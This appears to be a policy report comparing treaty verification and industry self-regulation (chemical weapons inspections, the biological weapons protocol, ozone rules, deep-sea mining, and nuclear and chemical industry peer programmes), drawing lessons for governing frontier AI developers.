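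By August 2015, the OPCW had completed 3,000 industry inspections, according to Diplomat Magazine (2015). It used to plan 241 a year, reduced the number during the pandemic, and planned 200 for each of 2024 and 2025. India hosted 14 in 2024, down from 22 in 2023. Few countries have plants in the strictest category, Schedule 1. In October 2025, OPCW (2025) counted 24 states with declared Schedule 1 facilities.

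Roughly 5,000 industrial sites worldwide are subject to inspection. If the OPCW chose among them at random, 200 visits a year would give each site a 4% chance of a visit in any year and about a one-in-three chance over ten years. The actual odds are higher for plants that handle more dangerous chemicals and lower for the rest.

Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) reported in *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia* that inspectors could work in the early years without exposing confidential information or unduly disrupting business. The ministry was describing its own country's performance, but the industry's worst fears do not seem to have come true there.

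### Whether the concessions weakened the treaty

Routine inspection is a modest deterrent because a plant is unlikely to be visited and gets several days' notice. It does not deter anyone who never declares a plant, since routine inspectors visit only declared sites. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, made the gas in its own facility.

The treaty deals with this partly by keeping the ban much broader than the inspections. It prohibits any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, in any quantity and whether or not it appears on a schedule. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or undeclared. The accused state has no veto, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. This inspection power is much stronger on paper than the one in MIRI's draft treaty, which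 would let the United States or China veto an inspection of itself. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the chemical weapons treaty's first 25 years.

Governments created some of the largest gaps. The 1998 US law implementing the treaty allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and prohibited inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Neither exception is in the treaty, and other countries could cite them as a precedent. The worst known violations also came from a state. OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force carried out chemical attacks after the country joined the treaty in 2013. More inspections of commercial plants would probably not have prevented these attacks.

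The companies' consent therefore somewhat reduced the regime's coverage, but by less than one might expect from a treaty they helped design. Their 1991 proposal would have widened coverage. Thresholds and short visits also let a small inspectorate concentrate on the plants that matter most, and the OPCW could hardly visit every maker of organic chemicals each year even if the companies allowed it.

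### Why American companies wanted ratification

The treaty restricts trade with countries that stay out, as the ozone agreement had already done. Three years after it took effect, members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. American negotiators had pushed for such penalties to pressure other countries, but by 1997 the Senate had still not approved the treaty and the penalties were about to apply to American companies. The manufacturers' association estimated that the penalties could put $600 million a year at risk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Industry strongly supports CWC*.

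This is about 1% of the industry's exports at the time, which Webber put at over $60 billion. The figure also came from the industry itself, during a lobbying campaign. The threat may have made the companies campaign harder, but it can't explain their original support for a ban, which dated from 1978. Webber told senators that the treaty would make other countries do what the United States was already doing. Congress had voted in 1985 to stop making chemical weapons and begin destroying the stockpile, and American companies already faced strict export controls.

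Opponents suspected another commercial motive. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the manufacturers might be hoping to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. Webber called such remarks shameful. Senator Jesse Helms, who led the opposition, argued that the association spoke for only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses, many of them small and unaware of it. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, said that large companies could cope with the rules and that this acted as a barrier to smaller competitors, an argument that could apply equally well to AI regulation.

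Not all small companies opposed the treaty. FAS's *Business backs the CWC* quotes a supportive letter from another trade association, whose 260 members were typically small businesses. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. It would have failed if eight senators had changed sides, so industry support may well have been important, particularly since opponents had made the burden on business one of their main arguments.

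### The biological protocol

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a system of checks in 1995. Brugger's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time* reports that the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, issued a compromise text in March 2001 to settle the remaining disputes. Under it, states would have declared biodefence work and certain other laboratories and plants. A new organisation would have made "transparency visits" to a random sample of the declared sites, and could have investigated a site or a disease outbreak if a state suspected a violation.

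PhRMA, the association of American drug makers, opposed routine visits throughout the negotiations, though it would accept investigations of specific accusations under strict safeguards. A company's microbial strains and how it grows them may be among its most valuable secrets, and an inspector could learn a good deal from seeing them. The companies also feared that a visit from weapons inspectors would damage an innocent firm's reputation.

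On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley told the conference that his government could not support the text and that no changes would fix it. He shared some of the drug makers' concerns, saying that a plant's capacity could reveal the size of a product's market and that even the arrangement of routine equipment could show a competitor how the company worked more efficiently. His full speech is in the State Department publication *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (International Information Programs, 2001).

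But Mahley's main argument was that the visits would find nothing. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. By contrast, almost any biological facility of reasonable size could be turned to weapons work. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they changed too often for anyone to keep an accurate list. Inspectors would visit a random sample of an almost random selection of sites, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons. American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce reliable information.

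Mahley raised two further objections. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and its declarations could reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Some countries were also demanding an end to the export controls that a group of mostly Western states applied to biological equipment, and the United States would not consider ending them.

The talks ended without a protocol. Rissanen (2001) stressed in *United States Rejects Protocol* that the United States had rejected further negotiations of this kind as well as the draft.

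### Whether industry support made the difference

PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization wrote to the Senate in support of the chemical treaty, even though drug makers opposed the inspection system for biological weapons. The most likely reason is that the chemical treaty required much less of them. Its strictest rules covered only a few drug companies, and it exempted production by biological processes. An industry's general attitude to inspection may therefore be a poor guide to how it will react to a particular scheme.

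The technical difficulty can't fully explain the American decision. More than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks supported using the chairman's text as the basis for a final agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. The supporters included European countries that had large drug industries and faced the same problem of telling a vaccine plant from a weapons plant. They also used a different standard of success, arguing that inspectors did not need to prove a country innocent as long as a government planning to cheat could not be confident of hiding it. The American negotiator James Leonard told Congress that even an imperfect protocol would make the United States safer, according to a summary by International Information Programs (2001).

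The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, reported that some diplomats suspected certain delegations of endorsing the text only because they expected Washington to reject it. The dispute over export controls might have prevented an agreement even if the United States had stayed in the talks.

Defence secrecy probably explains more of the difference between the two cases. It had also been a serious obstacle in the chemical talks, where the Office of Technology Assessment judged it a much greater problem than trade secrets. But the United States was giving up its chemical weapons and had less to hide as the negotiations went on, while its biodefence work was continuing. In September 2001, six weeks after Mahley's speech, the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial equipment and worked on a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, to study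 the threat. Officials said the work was defensive, but they would understandably not have wanted to declare it.

The US government's position may have been decisive by itself. Mahley said that American concerns had been consistent since 1995 and no redrafting could meet them, so better protection for drug companies would probably not have changed the result. President Reagan proposed the chemical treaty, President Bush signed it and President Clinton asked the Senate to approve it. Industry support made that policy easier to carry out, and the companies' knowledge made inspections more practical, but there is little evidence that companies could have produced a treaty against the government's wishes. Nobody can isolate the effect of industry support from only two cases that differ in so many ways.

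The rules for bringing each agreement into force also mattered. The chemical treaty needed ratification by any 65 countries, and it reached that number before either the United States or Russia, the owners of the two largest stockpiles, had ratified. American senators were deciding whether to join a system that would start without their country. The biological negotiators worked by consensus, and after the United States refused, the other states did not go ahead without it. An AI body with a rule like the chemical treaty's could also start despite a powerful holdout.

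The largest frontier AI data centres are few and recognisable, like the plants that make the ingredients of chemical weapons, but the trade secrets in frontier AI are closer to those in biology. A chemical inspector can confirm that a plant is not making sarin while learning very little about its products, whereas an embedded evaluator who tests a model for dangerous abilities has to study the product itself. AI companies may therefore want stronger guarantees about evaluators than chemical companies wanted about inspectors, even if their governments can compel them to grant access.

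### Biological verification in 2026

In December 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, including through compliance and verification. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system that everyone could trust, but he did not explain how it would work. At the start of 2026, the convention had no inspectorate and no agreed plan for creating one. The working group can continue until the next review conference, due by the end of 2027, but it decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

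## Ozone and deep-sea mining: what it costs to stay outside

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that refuse to join. Every UN member has now joined. The International Seabed Authority has a legal monopoly on licensing deep-sea mines beyond national waters, but the United States has stayed outside it for more than thirty years and lost very little. In 2025, a mining company whose subsidiaries held contracts with the Authority asked the US government for a permit instead.

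### The makers of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled hairspray, blew the bubbles in plastic foam and cleaned circuit boards. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the radiation that causes skin cancer.

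A small group of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. Five of them were American, and the largest, DuPont, accounted for about a quarter of world output. The United States and the European Community together made over two-thirds. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could survive without them.

In the 1970s, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but it maintained for years that no such evidence existed. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. When the threat of further regulation faded in the early 1980s, DuPont largely stopped looking for substitutes.

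### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont's position changed in two steps. In September 1986, the company and an industry alliance said they would accept international limits on the growth of CFC production. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, still told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. Eleven days later, a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

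The dates suggest that science prompted the 1988 decision, but science explains the 1986 one less well. British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but scientists still disagreed about its cause in 1986. Aircraft measurements did not tie it to chlorine until the autumn of 1987.

Domestic regulation better explains what happened in 1986. An environmental group had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to act, and a settlement required the agency to decide by 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. An international limit would also restrict DuPont's European competitors, which a purely American rule would not. Companies that expect regulation anyway may therefore prefer a treaty.

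*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) puts more weight on substitutes, arguing that DuPont saw a commercial opportunity in them. Substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them until governments restricted CFCs, and DuPont was well placed to supply them. The company had said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation guaranteed a market.

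DuPont did not have a full set of replacements in 1986, and the most promising chemicals still had to pass toxicity tests. Much of the research on them followed the threat of regulation. DuPont also could not count on keeping its customers, and many electronics companies later replaced CFC solvents with water-based cleaning or found they could skip cleaning altogether. The prospect of substitutes probably made a phase-out affordable for DuPont, but it probably wasn't why the company first changed its position.

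In late 1986, American negotiators proposed eventually eliminating nearly all CFC production, while DuPont supported only a limit on growth. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which called for halving production, six months before DuPont accepted that production should stop.

The United States also had good reason to act even if others did not. The EPA estimated in 1988 that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It put the benefits of acting alone at about $1.4 trillion. These figures depend heavily on the value the agency gave to lives saved far in the future, but even if it had overestimated the benefits tenfold, acting alone would have been worthwhile, which left the government little reason to cheat.

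### Trade bans and a fund

The 1987 agreement froze the use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halved it in stages. It would take effect once 11 countries accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Small countries therefore could not bring it into force alone, and no single country could block it.

From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries outside the agreement. From 1993, they also could not export CFCs to those countries or import goods from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Each new member left outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers, so the penalty for staying outside grew. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992.

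A country outside the protocol could avoid the trade restrictions without joining if it showed that it was meeting the protocol's limits. The restrictions therefore pressured countries to comply whether or not they accepted the treaty's authority.

Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. They decided in 1993 that this was impractical. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator's cooling system, but a clean circuit board looks the same whichever solvent the factory used.

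The trade bans alone did not bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol. Both had large domestic markets and could make their own CFCs, and they objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused. The protocol already gave developing countries an extra ten years to meet its limits. In 1990, its members added a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes, initially $160 million for three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

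By around 2020, richer countries had contributed about $4 billion to the fund. Barrett has emphasised the trade restrictions in explaining the protocol's success, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the payments because most countries faced both. The order of events suggests that the money mattered a good deal for China and India. No major CFC producer rejected both the trade terms and the payments for long.

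Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the protocol in September 1987. Later agreements turned its original cuts into a full phase-out, with a few exempt uses, which industrial countries had to complete by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. World production of CFCs, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone, fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 in 2001. In 2009, the protocol became the first UN treaty that every member state had ratified, and it now has 198 parties.

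Some cheating occurred even with universal membership. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising since about 2012. A study the following year used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase, about 7,000 tonnes a year, to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement and the emissions fell. Researchers had discovered the problem without needing access to Chinese factories, though about six years passed before anyone reported it publicly.

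### A legal monopoly over the seabed

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of humankind. No state can claim this seabed, and a company needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and sponsorship from a member state to mine it. The Authority's mandate is to "organize, regulate, and control" all mineral activities there, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), a record of the Authority's most recent annual meetings.

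Several industrial states rejected the original terms. A company would have had to survey two sites and leave one for the Authority, which planned to run its own mining business, the Enterprise. Companies could also have been required to sell the Enterprise their technology, and production limits would have protected countries with mines on land. The United States, under President Reagan, refused to sign the convention in 1982, and so did Britain and West Germany. France and Japan signed but did not ratify it. The United States had already passed its own law to license seabed miners, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, and some other industrial states passed similar laws.

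As the convention neared the number of ratifications it needed to take effect, the UN negotiated a second agreement to bring these states in. The 1994 agreement removed the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology. The Enterprise would start with joint ventures, and states would no longer have to finance its first mine. Industrial states also got more control over the Authority's Council. If the Council cannot reach consensus, it can decide most substantive matters by a two-thirds vote, but a majority in any of its voting groups can block the decision. Two of these groups, one for large consumers of the minerals and one for the largest investors in seabed mining, have only four members each, so three states in either can block a decision.

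Germany, France, Japan and Britain had all joined by 1997. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved either the agreement or the convention. In 2012, 34 senators said they would vote against the convention, which was enough to block it. In July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the Authority's members elected Italy to a Council seat on the understanding that Italy would give up the seat if the United States joined.

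The United States lost little by staying outside in those years because nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors (Center for Biological Diversity, *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium*, 2026), but its 2026 session again ended without a code for commercial mining (dpa-AFX, *Tiefseebergbau*, 2026). By the end of that session, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause until scientists knew more about the damage mining would do.

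This makes membership a disadvantage for companies that want to start mining. The chair of the Authority's technical commission told the July meeting that many contractors were spending much less on exploration than planned, and that they blamed the lack of commercial rules. The Authority's monopoly so far consists of deciding when mining may begin, and a company that accepts its decisions could wait indefinitely.

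### The Metals Company goes to Washington

The Metals Company is a Canadian firm with two subsidiaries that hold exploration contracts from the Authority. Nauru sponsors one, Nauru Ocean Resources, and Tonga sponsors the other, Tonga Offshore Mining. The contracts date from 2011 and 2012 and cover parts of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, an area of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

In March 2025, the company announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine under the 1980 US law. According to Reuters' *TMC Appoints Exxon Veteran Liam Mallon to Board*, it was the first such company to seek US permission to mine the international seabed. On 24 April, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction, to reduce American dependence on rival countries for minerals.

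In January 2026, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the 1980 law, published a rule allowing companies to apply for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit at the same time. The Metals Company applied the next day. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the company expanded the area it proposed to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Part of this larger area overlaps with areas that the company's subsidiaries hold from the Authority.

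NOAA found in May that the application met the law's requirements, which moved it to the next stage of review. It has also certified a separate exploration application from the company. Conservation groups challenged that certification in court on 30 September, arguing that the agency had withheld documents the public was entitled to see, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). (The center is one of the groups that sued.)

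NOAA had intended to decide by the end of October whether to certify the larger application, but postponed the decision to mid-December after receiving more than 1,600 public comments. Certification would not itself be a permit. The Metals Company says in *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026) that it expects to receive the permit before it starts testing its collection system at sea in the last quarter of 2027. A senior NOAA official told an industry conference in Japan that the agency would issue its first commercial permit within 12 months, according to van Dyke's pro-industry newsletter, *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

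The company may get money as well as permission from the US government. It is seeking agency funds for processing plants, and says it does not currently intend to raise other capital until at least one of those applications is complete. It had about $123 million available at the end of September and lost $28.4 million in the preceding quarter. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company's shares rose 13% on the morning it announced the mid-December date, so investors seem to take the American route seriously.

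Other companies are following. Legal 500 lists three more applicants for American exploration licences in the same part of the Pacific and mentions reports that nine companies in all were in talks with the administration.

### How the Authority responded

Delegates learned of the announcement near the end of a Council meeting in March 2025. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law. The US government considers its 1980 law sufficient authority and has never accepted the convention. It told the July 2026 meeting that it had so far only announced receiving applications and had not approved any.

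The law is less clear than Carvalho's warning implied on whether the convention's ban binds a country that never joined. In July 2026, she presented members with draft questions for the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the part of the UN's law-of-the-sea tribunal that handles such cases. One was whether the rule against appropriating the seabed had become customary law, which can bind states without their signing a treaty. China wanted to ask directly whether a country outside the convention breaks international law by acting alone. Russia also supported going to the tribunal, but other members thought the questions were too broad or wanted more time. The members agreed only to keep working on the questions before the 2027 session.

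The Authority has more power over the company's subsidiaries, which are still bound by their contracts. In 2025, the Council asked its technical commission to investigate whether contractors were breaking their obligations. Carvalho wrote to all 21 contractors in January 2026, and all replied that they had nothing to report. Two added that they considered her request unlawful.

At the end of May, the company's subsidiaries asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry. The Chamber ruled on 18 July that they had a plausible right to due process, and ordered the Authority to give them enough information to respond. The Chamber did not stop the inquiry or decide whether the subsidiaries had broken their contracts. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the orders as the first judicial guidance on how the Authority should use its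 discretion while such a case is pending.

*ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, goes further and argues that contractors now have a practical way to challenge the Authority early in an investigation, without waiting for a final decision. In The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026), its chief executive, Gerard Barron, praised the rulings and stressed the importance of strong institutions. His company was defending its rights under the Authority's system while applying for an American permit to mine outside it.

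Two days after the orders, the Council considered whether to extend the Nauru subsidiary's exploration contract. Greenpeace argued that the subsidiary's American sister company had used data collected under that contract in its US application. The Council approved the extension, along with those of a German and a Chinese contractor. Several governments said that the approval would not limit what the Authority could do after the inquiry. Refusing the extension because of an unfinished inquiry would have been difficult, particularly since the Chamber had also ordered the Authority to follow due process in considering it.

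The inquiry is moving slowly. The Council gave its technical commission until the end of the second part of the Authority's 2027 session to provide the information the contractors need. If the American process stays on schedule, The Metals Company could have its permit within months of that deadline.

Members could impose a larger penalty by refusing to buy the company's metals. Another of Carvalho's draft questions concerned members' duty not to recognise rights to minerals taken outside the Authority's system. That duty could provide a legal basis for an import ban. But refined nickel from the seabed is hard to distinguish from nickel mined on land, and the company wants to build its refining plant in the United States, where it could also look for customers. The July meetings produced no joint trade measure.

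Pressure on the company's suppliers might work better. The Metals Company is incorporated in Canada, and its offshore partner, Allseas, is based in Switzerland. Both countries belong to the Authority, and Legal 500 warns that companies mining under an American permit could face legal action in other countries. A government could also prosecute or withdraw support from a business under its jurisdiction without waiting for the Authority's consensus. Such action would probably be the most effective response, though it would cause a dispute with Washington.

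### What each holdout stands to lose

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Deep-sea mining |
|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | A small group of chemical companies, five of them American | 21 contractors with exploration rights, none mining commercially |
| Substitutes | New chemicals and processes became available within a few years, and CFC makers sold some of them | Mines on land supply the same metals, but a specialised seabed miner has little else to sell |
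| Cost of staying outside | Loss of supplies from members and of export markets for goods containing CFCs | Possible loss of the Authority's contracts, and lawsuits in member states |
| Powerful state willing to license a holdout | None for long; the United States pressed for strong controls | The United States |

Both industries have few producers, so the number of producers explains little of the difference. The American position explains much more. The Montreal trade bans never had to work against the United States, so their success does not show that similar bans would change its position. American power is only part of the reason for the Authority's weakness. The Authority also offered companies no date by which they could start mining, whereas DuPont could expect to earn money from substitutes if it accepted the limits.

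The two industries also had very different amounts at stake. DuPont could give up 2% of its revenue, but The Metals Company's whole business depends on permission to mine. Although a small company with limited cash should be relatively easy to deter, it could reject the Authority's timetable because a government with a large market, a licensing law and possibly subsidies was prepared to help it.

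Like the CFC industry, frontier AI has few producers and depends on trade, in its case for both customers and chips. Google and Meta, like DuPont, have other large businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to The Metals Company because they depend mainly on the technology that a limit would restrict. An AI developer that paused would have no obvious substitute to sell beyond its existing models, and a ban on products made with an unlawful model would face the same difficulty as a ban on circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Frontier AI most resembles seabed mining in that the United States, home to most of the leading developers, could shelter a holdout from an international body it had not joined. Its conduct over mining shows that this is possible, but not that it would do the same for AI, where an unsafe system could harm Americans directly.

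## Nuclear operators and chemical makers: industry norms with and without penalties

Companies sometimes hold each other to a common rule when no treaty or law requires it. American nuclear utilities have inspected one another's plants since 1980 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded after the Three Mile Island accident. American chemical companies started a looser programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Companies in both groups wanted to repair their industry's reputation, but a nuclear utility that fell behind faced much more serious consequences from its peers than a chemical company did.

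*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) described three ways that industry norms might change a company's behaviour without formal penalties. Executives whose company lags may feel ashamed in front of their peers. Employees may come to accept the standard as part of doing the job properly. Companies may copy a competitor's method because it saves money.

Many economists are more sceptical. If membership improves a company's image, companies with poor records have a reason to join. If nobody checks, members can adopt the standard on paper and skip the expensive work. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds the problem of free riding, since one company's failure often harms the whole industry.

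### How nuclear utilities inspect each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other utilities now had to worry that another accident would lead the public to demand the closure of every plant, since electricity can come from other sources. Walter McCarthy, who ran Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that each was a hostage of all the others. Joseph Rees built his account of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) around this idea in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

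The utilities also insured each other. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner has to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. The blogger Jack Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the industry acted so quickly. But in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for one accident, so fear of closure was probably the stronger motive. Congress raised the limit to $63 million in 1988, and it now exceeds $150 million.

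INPO's founders first considered a board of outsiders, but chose utility executives because they believed the industry would not accept outsiders' authority. INPO's teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, assess a plant's workers, equipment, procedures and management. By 2010 they had completed more than 1,200 reviews, an average of over 16 per plant.

At first, INPO sent its evaluations to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and found that their language was suspiciously tactful because chief executives were nervous that a blunt report might hurt their companies. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, who later led INPO, said confidentiality had made discussions more candid.

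INPO's president still showed the grades to all the chief executives at a closed annual meeting, putting the utilities' names on a screen in order, from those that had earned a one to the fours and fives. An executive who attended called it "management by embarrassment". Taylor and Wolak (2012) judge in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that this practice worked very well on the owners of poorly performing plants.

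A poor grade can also raise a utility's insurance costs. Ellis lists insurance rates among the things that make utilities accountable to INPO, and Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports more cautiously that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

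Taylor and Wolak's main example of INPO's power is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Repeated evaluations found that its managers would not enforce proper standards. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive and met him privately, but a further evaluation found many problems. INPO then formed a panel of industry executives, whose harsh criticism led the board to push the company's top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted.

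However, INPO was adding to pressure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which had ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The panel was therefore criticising a company that could not earn anything from the plant until it satisfied the government. King and Lenox, who borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", also note that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

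### Whether INPO made plants safer

American reactors produced less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns became rarer after Three Mile Island, and the risk fell most at the plants where it had been highest. INPO's index of safety and performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that credited INPO's work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

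Taylor and Wolak give other reasons for the improvement. The NRC changed its oversight, large companies bought or began running smaller companies' plants, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for producing more. These are difficult to separate from INPO's effect because every utility with a nuclear plant joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this problem is common when a whole industry adopts a programme at once.

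Most of these figures also measure reliability better than the risk of a disaster. The United States has had no major reactor accident since 1979, but such accidents are rare. About 100 reactors operating for 45 years add up to about 4,500 reactor-years. Even if each reactor had a one in 4,500 risk of an accident per year, there would be a 37% chance of no accident in that time.

At least one plant has had a close call. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the problem in time. INPO probably made plants safer, but nobody can say by how much.

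It helps that much of what INPO asks for is profitable. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that a plant spends roughly $10 million recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown. Some security measures might also be profitable for AI developers, but a pause would not be.

New companies are now testing INPO's authority. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully. Many of the newcomers have never built a reactor or seen what INPO's methods can save. An accident at a newcomer's plant could still ruin the established utilities, which can't make the newcomers join.

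### The world association

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989. WANO copied INPO's peer reviews and its exchange of information about incidents, and nearly every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant now belongs. The operators set up WANO without a treaty, while their governments still had nuclear missiles aimed at each other. This is encouraging for cooperation between American and Chinese AI developers on technical safety, if their governments allow it.

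WANO has no equivalent of the NRC to work with. Each country has its own regulator, some of which are weak, and no international authority can close a plant that worries WANO's reviewers. Insurance rules also differ between countries. Governments own many operators, so a manager who returns embarrassed from a meeting may have to persuade a ministry to pay for the repairs.

The owner of the Fukushima plant was a WANO member when a tsunami caused three of the plant's reactors to melt down in 2011. WANO's members then agreed to have every plant reviewed at least once every four years and to look more closely at plant design and preparations for severe accidents. They could have adopted these measures earlier, but WANO can examine its members only as closely as they agree to.

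### Responsible Care

The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies. The researcher Jennifer Nash has observed that codes of conduct like Responsible Care tend to appear in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

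The Chemical Manufacturers Association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures companies should have but set no limits on pollution. A company could, for example, meet a requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper.

Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A board member of the association described this approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 had never done so.

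King and Lenox tested Responsible Care with data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of factories' emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Membership in the programme grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox gave more weight to the more toxic of the 246 chemicals they followed. A pound of arsenic, for example, counted for as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount. This let them compare companies of different sizes that made different products.

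Large companies, well-known companies and companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, but membership had no statistically significant effect once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. They were therefore fairly confident that the programme had not made members improve faster, but less sure that it had slowed them down.

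The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Members improved at about the same rate as before Responsible Care, while non-members improved faster than they had before. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate its benefit to the public.

### Later studies and outside certification

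Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that King and Lenox's second analysis was imprecise because few companies had joined or left during the period. They also wanted to account for the possibility that the companies that joined had been different from the start, so they used the characteristics of a company's other plants. If local pressure at a New Jersey plant leads Dow to join, for example, its Louisiana plant becomes part of the programme for reasons unrelated to its own pollution.

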